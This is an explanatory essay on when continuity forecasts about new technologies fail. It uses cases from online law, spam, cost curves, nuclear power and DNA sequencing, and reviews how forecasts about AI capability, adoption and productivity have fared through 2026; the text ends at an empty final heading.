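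In the United States, the problem was whether online services were liable for libel posted by their users. A newspaper is generally responsible for libellous letters it prints, while a bookshop is responsible for a libellous book only if it knew or should have known about the libel. In 1991 a federal court treated the online service CompuServe as a bookshop. In 1995 a New York court treated its competitor Prodigy as a newspaper, because Prodigy removed some offensive posts. A company could therefore make itself liable by moderating what its users posted. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, under which online services are not treated as the publisher of what other people post.

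Copyright provides weaker evidence that new rules were necessary. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 banned breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, although Easterbrook had doubted that the law needed to change. Lessig had worried that such locks would stop people from doing things copyright law allows, such as quoting a passage. The Act dealt with this only partly, through exemptions that officials review every three years. By 2009 record companies were selling most downloads without locks anyway. Legislatures also pass laws because industries lobby for them, so a new statute doesn't prove that the old law failed.

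Data protection laws are older than the web. The German state of Hesse passed one in 1970, and Sweden followed in 1973. Older privacy law mostly protected secrets, but these laws also cover ordinary facts, such as what someone bought last week. The European Union's current rules let regulators fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide revenue, and in 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion. Several US states have passed data protection laws, but there is still no general federal one, so the claim that computers raise only old legal problems has arguably lasted longer in the United States.

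### Old problems and failed remedies

One explanation for this mixed record is that changes in cost, scale or speed can make an old remedy ineffective even when the kind of problem is not new. Lessig observed that there are special laws against stealing cars and planes but none against stealing skyscrapers, because nobody can carry one away. Many laws similarly rely in part on the difficulty of breaking them.

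Junk email is a good example. An advertiser breaks even when

share of recipients who buy = cost per message ÷ profit per sale

Before email, nobody needed a strict law against junk mail because postage kept it within limits. Suppose each sale brings in $10. If a letter costs 30 cents to print and post, about one recipient in 33 has to buy for the sender to break even. Lessig reported that a list of 10 million email addresses cost $100, or a thousandth of a cent each. If sending the messages costs nothing more, one buyer in a million is enough.

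Scale matters when punishment is supposed to deter people:

expected penalty = chance of being caught × penalty

If the authorities can catch 100 offenders a year and there are 1,000, each offender has a 10 percent chance of being caught. If there are a million, the chance falls to 0.01 percent. To keep the same deterrent, the authorities then need either 1,000 times as many prosecutions or penalties 1,000 times as large. Between 2003 and 2008, American record companies sued about 35,000 of the tens of millions of people sharing music. In 2009 a jury ordered a Minnesota woman to pay $1.92 million for sharing 24 songs. Courts later cut the award to $222,000.

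Easterbrook's "more prosecutors" was therefore not a practical answer to file sharing, but his suggestion of cheap automatic payment was much better. He pointed out that computers lower the cost of buying a copy as well as making one. Music streaming services now charge listeners a flat subscription or play them advertisements, and pay rights holders a share of the revenue based on how often people play their songs.

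The explanation doesn't fit every case, though:

| Problem | What the old remedy relied on | What changed | Cost, scale or speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junk email | Postage | Sending became almost free | Yes |
| Copied music | A small number of copiers | Tens of millions could copy | Yes |
| Customer records | The labour of keeping them | Computers recorded everything automatically | Yes |
| Computerised share trading | Time to do the arithmetic | Many traders could sell at once | Yes |
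| Libel by users | Editors who read letters before printing them | Prodigy's users posted 60,000 messages a day, and it resembled both a newspaper and a bookshop | Partly |
| Breaking into computers | A forged document | A password was not a document | No |
| Ownership of software | A line between texts and machines | A program was both | No |
| Pornography and children | Sellers who could see the buyer | Websites could not | No |

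The old rules covered particular categories of things, and hacking and software did not fit them. German judges faced the same difficulty when they had to decide whether electricity was a thing, and its price was irrelevant. For pornography, the problem was a lack of information about people's ages. One could call this a rise in the cost of checking someone's age, but if every change counts as a change in cost, the explanation can't be wrong and explains very little. The table also can't show how often a large fall in cost leaves the old remedy intact, because it includes only problems that caused trouble.

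Given this explanation, it is useful to ask what made an old remedy work and whether that will still be true with a new technology. Someone who asked this about email in 1995 could have predicted spam, but the solution was harder to predict. In 2003 Congress required commercial emails to have honest headers and a way to unsubscribe, but spam kept growing for years, and email providers' filters did far more than the law to keep it out of people's inboxes.

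## Which signals came before the failures, and how often were they false alarms?

Sending an email cost almost nothing years before spam became a serious problem, so people could have foreseen it. Other failures may have had warnings too, and six possible signals seem worth testing: a long, steep fall in cost, a small input growing fast enough to matter soon, uses with no predecessor, old rules that give contradictory results, adopters who reorganise around the technology, and heavy investment or high share prices. A useful signal must be visible before a continuity forecast fails, and it must be less common among technologies for which the forecast held.

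### Two centuries of falling costs

HumanProgress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* reports the economist William Nordhaus's calculations of how long people had to work to buy 1,000 lumen-hours of light, about what an old 60-watt bulb gives in 70 minutes. The time fell from 5.4 hours in 1800 to 13 minutes in 1900 and less than half a second in 1992. It fell by about 3 percent a year in the nineteenth century and almost 8 percent a year in the twentieth. According to BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, George Washington calculated that burning one good candle for five hours a night would cost him £8 a year, or more than $1,000 in today's money.

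Nobody had this series in 1879, and it would have been little help in predicting the biggest surprise, which came in factories. Light also didn't take up a growing share of the economy as it got cheaper. Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) cites an estimate that the world has spent 0.72 percent of its income on light for 300 years, because people used more as the price fell. The British figures in *Seven centuries of energy services* instead imply that light's share of income fell to about a seventh of its earlier level between 1800 and 2000. The price fell to less than a three-thousandth of what it had been and people used 6,500 times as much light, so spending per person roughly doubled while income per person rose 15-fold.

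Spending can understate the benefit, though. Bresnahan and Gordon point out in *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"* (1996) that cheap light let people use their evenings for reading or entertainment, which had been too expensive before.

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) found that the cost of computation fell about 7 trillion-fold between hand calculation in 1850 and the computers of 2006. Almost all of this decline came after a trend break around 1944. Before then, the cost had fallen by only a few percent a year, probably close to the average for the whole economy. It then fell by about 31 percent a year until 1980 and 47 percent a year after that.

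Darwin therefore had no long, steep fall to go on when he wrote in 1946, but he did have a different clue in the growing production of calculating machines. Nordhaus estimates that manufacturers had made a total of about 8,200 by 1900 and 910,000 by 1920, when offices wanted them for bookkeeping. Anyone who knew this had reason to expect more than one customer for a faster machine.

The fall in the cost of computing was easy to see by 1965, but it did not help forecasters with timing. Computing got much cheaper throughout the productivity slowdown that puzzled Solow. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) cited the "continuing precipitous price decline" of information technology as a reason for optimism about growth, just as productivity growth was slowing again. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) found that the cost of computation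 kept falling rapidly after that slowdown began, and that the decline slowed only from the mid-2010s.

### Error bars on a trend

Forecasters usually extend a cost trend in one of two ways. Wright's law comes from a 1936 study of aircraft costs by the engineer Theodore Wright, and ties cost to experience:

cost of a unit = cost of the first unit × (total units made so far)^(−b)

Each doubling of total production multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, a doubling cuts the cost by about 20 percent. The general form of Moore's law uses time instead:

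cost after t years = cost today × e^(μt)

where μ is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. If total production grows at a steady percentage rate, the two laws give the same forecast. They come apart when production suddenly speeds up or stops.

Neither formula gives the chance that a trend will fail. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, added this to Moore's law by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk:

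log cost next year = log cost this year + μ + a random shock

The shocks accumulate, so the forecast gets less certain each year. The forecaster may also have μ slightly wrong, and this error grows with time as well. With m past yearly changes to learn from, the variance of the error τ years ahead is roughly

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock.

Their example was the price of solar panels, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013. Over the previous 33 years μ had been −0.10 and K had been 0.15. The central forecast for 2030, 17 years ahead, is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or $0.15. The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.15 × √(17 + 17²/33), or 0.76, in the logarithm of the price. But good and bad years tend to come in runs, and allowing for this raises the figure to about 1.03. The chance that the price in 2030 will be no lower than in 2013 is then about 5 percent, because the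 logarithm of the price would have to be at least 1.7, or 1.65 standard deviations, above the forecast. The range within two standard deviations of the forecast is about 2 cents to $1.18, which is very wide for a trend this steady. By 2024 Chinese factories were selling panels for around 10 cents a watt, already below the central forecast for 2030.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method on past data by forecasting the costs of 53 technologies up to 20 years ahead, using only the five yearly changes before each forecast date. The errors in more than 6,000 forecasts were close to the size the model predicted, though progress over the longest periods was slightly slower than forecast. This is good evidence for same-trend claims about cost. But they had started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement over the full data. One was American nuclear electricity, which a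 forecaster in 1960 would not have known to leave out.

Their list also gives a rough idea of how often a steep fall in cost is a false alarm. Thirteen of the technologies got cheaper by about 10 percent a year or more. Seven were industrial materials, such as polyester, polypropylene and titanium, and another was solar panels. Only four were parts for computing and communications: transistors, memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes. The last was DNA sequencing. Only those four and DNA sequencing got cheaper by at least 30 percent a year, so a higher threshold removes most of the false alarms. The estimate is rough because the four are closely related and the researchers included whatever technologies they could find data for.

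### Signals from users and courts

A small input can become important quickly, and growth accounting suggests a way to estimate when:

years to wait = ln(target share ÷ present share) ÷ growth rate of the share

In David's figures, computers' share of equipment services rose from 0.56 percent in 1979 to 4.9 percent in 1985, a logarithmic growth rate of about 36 percent a year. Extending that rate from 1985 would have predicted a share of 13.8 percent in about three years (ln(13.8 ÷ 4.9) ÷ 0.36), but it took five. This is a respectable forecast of how many computers businesses would have, but productivity growth did not speed up until 1995. The faster growth may also be temporary. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) distinguish general-purpose technologies from innovations that raise productivity growth only until everyone who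 wants them has them.

Uses with no predecessor are hard to identify because whether a use is new depends on how broadly it is described. From the late 1880s manufacturers used electric current to extract aluminium, which neither gas nor steam engines could do directly. Searching millions of web pages in a second was also new. But Bresnahan and Gordon write that people have always wanted to travel and be entertained, and that workplaces have always needed to write and calculate. Under descriptions that broad, almost no use is new. The work of early computers was mostly not new even under a narrow description, because before 1951 they mainly did calculations that people already did by hand.

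Contradictory legal rulings came early. German judges refused to treat electric current as a thing in 1896, more than twenty years before the surge in factory productivity, and American courts had disagreed about online libel by 1995. But photocopiers also divided the courts, and in 1908 the US Supreme Court held that a player-piano roll was not a copy of the sheet music, a year before Congress changed the law. Neither photocopiers nor player pianos transformed the economy. This signal is useful for same-problem claims and probably for little else.

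Reorganisation by adopters is closer to what forecasters want to know. Engineers were already building some factories around unit drive before 1920, and a visitor could have seen that these firms no longer used the motor as a substitute steam engine. Bresnahan and Gordon explain that adapting to an invention can take far longer than making it, because a new good needs complements, such as roads for cars or software for computers. By the time most firms have adapted, the continuity forecast is already failing. Reorganisation can also be a mistake. General Motors built factories around robots in the 1980s and still trailed Toyota's less automated plants in productivity.

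### Patents as an early warning

Economists have looked for earlier signs in patents, which list the older patents they build on. Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), in *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data*, expected the patents behind a general-purpose technology to attract citations from many fields, to set off rapid growth in patenting, and to go on attracting citations for unusually long. They measured the spread across fields by

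generality = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

where each s is the share of a patent's citations that comes from one field. A patent cited by only one field scores 0, and one cited equally by four fields scores 0.75.

Hall and Trajtenberg tried these measures on the 780 most heavily cited US patents granted between 1967 and 1999. Used separately, the measures gave conflicting results. The most general patents were often in chemistry, partly because the patent office divides chemistry into many classes. The fastest-growing classes were in computing, while the patents with the slowest citations were mostly in older fields such as packaging. They then kept only patents in the top fifth for generality, for the generality of the patents citing them, and for growth of their class over the next five years. Of the 20 that remained, 18 concerned information and communication technology. The other two covered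 a process for papermaking and sewage treatment, and absorbable surgical stitches.

Hall and Trajtenberg call this a "qualified success", which seems fair for recognising such technologies afterwards, but it is weak evidence that anyone could have used the method to forecast them. They knew by 2004 what kind of technologies the measures should pick, and they combined the measures after seeing what each one picked. Citations also arrive slowly. Inventors hardly cited one Siemens patent on computer design, filed in 1976, until it expired in 1994, and then cited it more than 200 times. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2018) describes a newer method with the same limitation. It identifies patents whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, so it can't be used until the later patents exist.

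In the first test of electricity, in 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas applied similar measures to patents that publicly traded companies held in the 1920s, and rejected the idea that electricity was a general-purpose technology. American patents did not list citations until 1947, so the test depended on what inventors chose to cite decades later. *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007) argued that patents were the wrong evidence for effects on productivity, and found that electrification clearly raised energy productivity in Swedish industries that used electricity for several purposes. *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT* (2017) examined patents from 1860 to 1930 and found that electricity did meet the criteria. Researchers still disagreed about this more than a century after Edison's lamp, so patents would hardly have helped an investor in 1890.

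### Too cheap to meter

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children could expect "electrical energy too cheap to meter". Some people think he meant nuclear fusion, which was then the subject of a secret programme, but the public took the phrase as a promise about fission reactors.

The hope had some basis in physics, since a kilogram of uranium-235 can release about as much heat as 2,800 tonnes of coal. But most of the cost of nuclear electricity comes from building the plant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant costs $5,000 per kilowatt and runs for 8,000 hours a year, and that the owner must pay 10 percent of the construction cost, or $500 per kilowatt, each year in interest and depreciation. The electricity then costs $500 ÷ 8,000, or 6.25 cents per kilowatt-hour, even if the fuel is free.

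Nuclear power in the United States showed several of the signals. Utilities ordered about 250 reactors by 1978, and in the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have around 1,000 by 2000. Nuclear power's share of American electricity rose from 1.4 percent in 1970 to 9 percent in 1975, and if it had grown by the same factor over the next five years, it would have passed half. Insurers would not fully cover a major accident, so in 1957 Congress wrote special rules on liability. The government also explored uses with no predecessor, setting off 27 nuclear tests between 1961 and 1973 to find out whether explosions could dig harbours or free natural gas.

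US utilities later cancelled almost half of their reactor orders, including every one placed after 1973. In 2000 the country had 104 reactors, which supplied about a fifth of its electricity. Part of the explanation is a failed continuity forecast. Planners had assumed that electricity demand would keep doubling every ten years, or growing about 7 percent a year, but it grew only about 2 percent a year in the decade after 1973.

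Farmer and Lafond show that American nuclear electricity generally became two or three times as expensive over its history, while forecasts of its cost were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. By the mid-1970s, forecasters would have had good reason for doubt if they had looked at the measured cost of finished plants rather than the expected cost of the next one.

The same-use claim was right about nuclear power. By 1990, reactors supplied about three-quarters of France's electricity, but French households still had meters and the economy had not grown markedly faster than its neighbours'. A reactor replaces the furnace in a power station and changes nothing beyond the turbine, so customers had no reason to reorganise how they used electricity.

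### The thousand-dollar genome

DNA sequencing is a harder case because it had most of the signals, including the steep fall in cost that nuclear power lacked. Its cost fell faster than that of any other technology in Farmer and Lafond's list, by about 57 percent a year, compared with 39 percent for transistors. Sequencing a human genome cost roughly $100 million in 2001 and a little over $1,000 in 2015.

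In 1998 the writer Jeremy Rifkin forecast a "biotech century" in which genes would be the main raw material of a new economy. In June 2000 President Clinton said that the genome would revolutionise the treatment of most diseases, if not all. Shares in Celera Genomics, the company racing the public genome project, had passed $200 early that year, but lost more than 90 percent of their value by the end of 2002. Sequencing also brought new uses, such as testing a fetus for Down's syndrome from the mother's blood. American courts applying old rules overruled one another on whether genes could be patented, until the Supreme Court decided in 2013 that natural DNA could not be.

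Sequencing has changed biology and the treatment of some cancers, but it has had no visible effect on national productivity. Growth was slow in most rich countries while sequencing costs were falling fastest. Most doctors still work much as they did, and the tests often give them little they can act on. The effect on productivity could still come. In 1907, 25 years after Edison opened his New York power station, electricity had not had much effect on productivity either.

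### Why share prices are a weak signal

A share price depends on the profits that investors expect one company to make. A simple formula for it is

price = next year's profit ÷ (required return − growth rate of profit)

Suppose a company will earn $1 a share next year and investors require a return of 8 percent. The share is worth $20 if they expect profits to grow by 3 percent a year forever, and $50 if they come to expect 6 percent. The change in expectations more than doubles the price before the technology has had any effect.

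Profits are also a poor measure of a technology's benefit to everyone else, because competition passes most of that benefit to customers. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, a 2004 paper also by Nordhaus, estimated the innovators' share at about 2 percent. The companies that will earn the profits may also not be publicly traded yet. Bart Hobijn and Boyan Jovanovic argued in 2001 that the American stock market fell in 1973 and 1974 partly because investors saw that computers would hurt established companies, while the firms that would gain had not yet gone public. If they are right, a crash can signal a coming break as much as a boom can.

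Share prices have been wrong in both directions. Investors in Brush's arc lights in 1882 were right that electricity would be enormous, but they lost nearly everything. Between March 2000 and October 2002, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by 78 percent while internet traffic in the United States kept doubling every year. Spending on equipment is a little more informative, because a company must risk its own money on a use for the technology, but the fibre glut shows that it is unreliable too.

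### The signals side by side

The table covers whether each signal was visible before the break, or before the date when people expected one.

| Signal | Electricity in US factories, 1920s | First computers, around 1950 | Internet, around 2000 | Nuclear power (no break) | DNA sequencing (no break so far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, steep fall in cost | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Small input growing fast | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
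| Uses with no predecessor | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Old rules giving contradictory results | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Adopters reorganising | Yes | No | Partly | No | In laboratories |
| Heavy investment or high share prices | Yes, but 40 years early | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the signals was present for the first computers, so a forecaster who waited for one would have made the same mistake as Darwin and Hartree. New uses and heavy investment look like the worst signals because both appeared in the two cases where no break followed. Reorganisation looks best, though a fuller table would have to include General Motors and its robots. The electricity column also depends on the country. Ristuccia and Solomou found that productivity gains from electric power varied widely across five economies, so the same signals may have been right in the United States and false alarms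 elsewhere.

These cases do not give a reliable hit rate for any signal. With only two non-breaks, a signal's false-alarm rate can only be zero, a half or one, and judging one cell differently would change it by a half. Even a signal that appears in both could be fairly rare. If it occurred in 22 percent of all technologies that break nothing, it would appear in two independent cases about one time in 20 (0.22² ≈ 0.05). Hindsight makes the problem worse for the non-breaks as well as the three successes. Nuclear power and DNA sequencing make good examples of false alarms because so many people expected so much of them. A fair test would start from a list of new technologies drawn up in, say, 1950, with the signals recorded before anyone knew the results.

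## How have continuity forecasts about AI fared so far?

Hardly anyone who forecast the future of electricity or the first computers gave a probability, but some forecasters of AI have. In 2022 a research group ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, with 169 participants and 172 questions. Some participants were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions now have known answers.

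Most of these forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The claim that AI would spread no faster than earlier technologies also looks wrong, at least when measured by number of users. But people who doubted that AI would transform the economy within a few years have been right so far.

### What AI can do

Three of the questions were about how well language models would score on a test. A fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

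| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold standard in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The models beat expectations on all three tests. The low probabilities alone wouldn't show that the forecasts were mistaken, because a test has many possible scores and each gets only a small share of the probability. The results surprised the experts too, although they had given these outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters.

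Two well-known AI safety researchers had also estimated, in February 2022, the chance that AI would win gold at the olympiad by 2025. Paul Christiano, who expected AI to progress fairly smoothly, put it at less than 8 percent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected sudden jumps, put it at more than 16 percent. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but his probability was only about twice Christiano's, and he too thought gold was unlikely.

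The tournament's forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did that year.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Schnaars's advice to assume that the future will be like the present would therefore have scored well on these questions overall, but it would have missed most of what happened in AI. Albright and Schnaars had found computing to be a similar exception decades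 earlier. The four AI results are weaker evidence than they appear, because progress in language models drove all four.

Researchers soon needed harder tests. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) introduced one that covers many academic disciplines, and the best model scored 8 percent on the full set. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent. That model could use tools, so the comparison slightly overstates the gain, but the gain took less than two years.

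Mathematics has changed even more abruptly. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted less than half a problem, and the previous record for a full year was four. The new rate can't last, since only 68 problems remain on the list, but it is hard to see it as anything but a break from the trend.

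### How fast people took it up

Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video on request. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) compared its spread with that of the personal computer and the internet. To get comparable answers, they copied the wording of questions the US government had asked about computers since 1984. They counted the years from each technology's first mass-market product, which they took to be the IBM PC (August 1981), the commercial internet (April 1995) and ChatGPT (November 2022).

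In 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, 27 percent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs. In 1984, three years after the IBM PC appeared, 25 percent used a computer at work. The gap was much larger outside work, where 34 percent used AI and 5 percent used computers. The 2026 edition of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* concludes that AI has spread faster than the PC at work as well.

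In August 2026, 60.8 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, according to the latest figures in Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which the same economists help to run. That was less than four years after ChatGPT's release, while the internet took about seven years to reach 60 percent. At work, AI use has reached about 44 percent in a third of the time that PCs took.

The start dates, which Bick and colleagues chose partly by asking ChatGPT, are debatable. Three popular home computers went on sale in 1977, and counting from then would make PC adoption look even slower. But counting AI from 2020, when OpenAI opened its GPT-3 language model to outside programmers, would remove much of AI's lead in adoption at work.

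AI also spread quickly partly because people already had computers and internet access, Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2024). The older technologies lacked this advantage. A household that wanted electric light in 1900 needed someone to run a cable to the house, but people can now use a chatbot just by opening a website, often for free.

New technologies have been spreading faster for a long time. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70 percent of American households and the telephone about six, but Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that later technologies have tended to get there sooner. This comparison includes only technologies that reached 70 percent, so it leaves out the ones that stalled. The claim that AI would take as long as the PC to spread was wrong, but someone who expected adoption lags to keep shrinking would have been less surprised.

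Use at work may also have stopped growing for now. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that it rose from 40.7 percent of workers in November 2025 to 45.2 percent in May 2026. In August it was 40.5 percent. The earlier surveys covered about 3,500 workers each, and with samples that size a fall of nearly five points is probably too large to be chance. One summer survey is weak evidence of a decline, but it is odd that use at work was no higher than nine months earlier, when the models were much weaker.

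### Users or hours?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who argues that AI is a "normal technology", objects to counting users at all. In slides for a World Bank conference, he pointed out that when 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The effect on productivity is roughly

gain in output per hour = share of hours with AI × gain during those hours

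He estimated the total gain at 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which implies that AI makes people 25 percent more productive while they use it.

Both the hours workers spend using AI and the time it saves them have since grown, though from a low base. In August 2026 workers used AI for 5.3 percent of their hours, and by their own estimate it saved them 2.1 percent of all work time, up from 1.4 percent in late 2024. That increase would add about 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity if workers turned all the saved time into extra output. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that some estimates assume this, but workers presumably take some of the saved time as breaks.

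The objection is a good one, but hours are an imperfect measure too. The government's 1984 survey asked only whether people used a computer at work, so it can't show whether early PC use was just as light. Hours are also a less useful measure of AI agent use, because an agent can work for a long time on an instruction that took a minute to type.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers use AI, but that share exceeds 70 percent in only one occupation in six and for no single task. People with very similar jobs therefore differ a lot in whether they use it.

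The study also tested earlier predictions of which jobs AI would affect. Each explained between 5 and 53 percent of the variation in AI use across occupations. Clerical workers use AI less than the predictions implied, perhaps because of data privacy rules. By contrast, secretaries and other office staff were among the first to use computers in 1984. Bick and colleagues expect people to use AI more, because those who have learned to use it for one task tend to try it on others.

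### What it has done to the economy

Carollo and colleagues found in a Federal Reserve staff paper that AI had sharply raised investment in data centres, and had pushed up the prices of memory chips and software enough to affect overall inflation. Its effects on national productivity were still small, and the recent pickup in productivity growth was mostly due to reasons that predated generative AI. The researchers still think large and lasting gains are likely, and cite the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a sign that AI is already speeding up research.

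Syverson (2026), an economist at the University of Chicago, reports that American output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since the middle of 2022. If the faster rate continued for ten years, income per person would be 7 percent higher than at the old rate. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026 at 2.1 percent, so there is no sign of further acceleration. The professional forecasters' early 2023 forecast of 1.3 percent has been too low so far, but AI probably isn't the main reason growth has exceeded it.

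The acceleration began before companies were spending much on AI. Syverson also found that industries that used AI more had contributed more to the acceleration, but the link was weak enough to be chance. The link more than doubled in strength when he left out retail, which had sped up without using much AI. He admits that dropping an inconvenient industry is "thin statistical ice".

Researchers at regional Federal Reserve banks found a similar pattern. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) reports that a few industries account for most of the pickup in productivity growth and that AI use explains little of it. The St. Louis Fed found that industries with more AI use had grown faster in both the United States and Europe, but warned that they may have been speeding up already. The survey of executives in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues,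 2026) found that measured gains were smaller than the executives believed.

Syverson gives a reason not to conclude too much from weak productivity figures. Companies have to train staff and redesign their work before AI makes them more productive. National accounts treat this as a cost and leave out the value of what it creates, so measured productivity is too low at first and too high later. He calls this the productivity J-curve and thinks the first phase can last more than ten years. This is quite plausible given what happened with electric motors, but it also lets an optimist explain away almost any disappointing figure until the mid-2030s.

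### Frey's verification tax

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, expects productivity growth to stay below the roughly 3 percent a year of the late 1990s and early 2000s. He reasons that a spreadsheet doesn't invent arithmetic and a search engine doesn't invent sources, but AI can be wrong in ways that look convincing. Someone who is responsible for the result therefore has to check it:

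net time saved = time saved on the draft − time spent checking it

Suppose a legal brief takes ten hours to write without AI and one hour with it. The lawyer saves three hours if checking takes six, but loses an hour if checking takes ten because the lawyer has to look up every case again. In April 2026 the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for a court filing after opposing lawyers found it was full of invented citations.

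Frey's evidence comes mainly from two studies. In one, an AI assistant made customer-support workers about 14 percent more productive, and novices gained the most. In the other, a randomised trial by the evaluation group METR, experienced programmers working on their own projects were about 19 percent slower with AI. Changes to a large program are harder to check than customer-support answers.

The argument explains the present better than it predicts the future. METR's trial used tools from early 2025, which are now very old. Checking should take less time as models make fewer mistakes, and it already takes little time where a computer can do it, as with many programs and formal proofs. Frey also makes earlier computers sound easier to use than they were, since office workers lost time to formatting and printers. His forecast is holding so far, since 2.1 percent is well below 3 percent,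 but he gave no date by which to judge it.

Frey's continuity forecast is also unusual because he expects AI to have a modest effect for the opposite reason to most people who expect one. He thinks AI is different from earlier computers, while they think it is similar.

Diane Coyle, a Cambridge economist, makes the more usual argument in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). Electricity generation is only about 2 percent of Britain's economy and printing 0.5 percent, because successful technologies become cheap and people spend their money on other things. She expects the same of AI, and contrasts this with Anthropic's scenarios of 2.4, 5.4 or even 15.4 percent annual growth, the last of which would double the economy in about five years. Her argument is a good reason to doubt that AI companies will end up as most of the economy, but it is less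 useful for judging how fast the economy could grow while AI was getting cheaper.

### Forecasts of a break that have come due

Forecasts that AI would soon replace people have a poor record, going back to Simon's prediction that machines could do any human work by 1985. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American hospitals were still short of radiologists. Hinton has since said he was wrong about the timing but right about the direction. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million self-driving taxis on the road in 2020, but there were none at the end of that year.

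Frey himself co-wrote the most quoted forecast of this kind. In 2013 he and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, "perhaps over the next decade or two". Ten years later unemployment was below 4 percent. But they were estimating which jobs machines could technically do, and many people who quoted the number ignored this.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made some of the most specific recent forecasts. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, which was too early for the software industry as a whole. In May 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. The first year passed without any such rise in unemployment, but the five-year period runs until 2030.

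Syverson says that Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have both tried to walk back predictions about job losses. He concludes from the early studies that AI has had "remarkably little employment effect". Most businesses surveyed for the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption* expected AI to change their staffing little or not at all over the next year. Carollo and colleagues find some effect on people at the start of their careers and in a few narrow occupations, which is where Amodei expected it, but the effect is far smaller than he predicted.

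It is too early to say whether the economist Tyler Cowen or the statistician Nate Silver was right about when AI would match the best human forecasters. In 2025 Cowen expected it within one or two years and Silver expected it to take 10 to 15, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. Professional forecasters outscored AI bots in all four quarterly contests up to mid-2025, and by more in the last two than in the first two. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the professionals still lead individual bots, so one year was too short, but Cowen's two-year limit has not yet passed.

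The failed forecasts here were mostly about AI replacing people in real jobs, while the surprises in the 2022 tournament were about tests and competitions. Besides reading scans, a radiologist talks to other doctors, performs procedures and takes legal responsibility for the diagnosis, so a model can pass a test of reading scans years before a hospital needs fewer radiologists.

### What forecasters expect now

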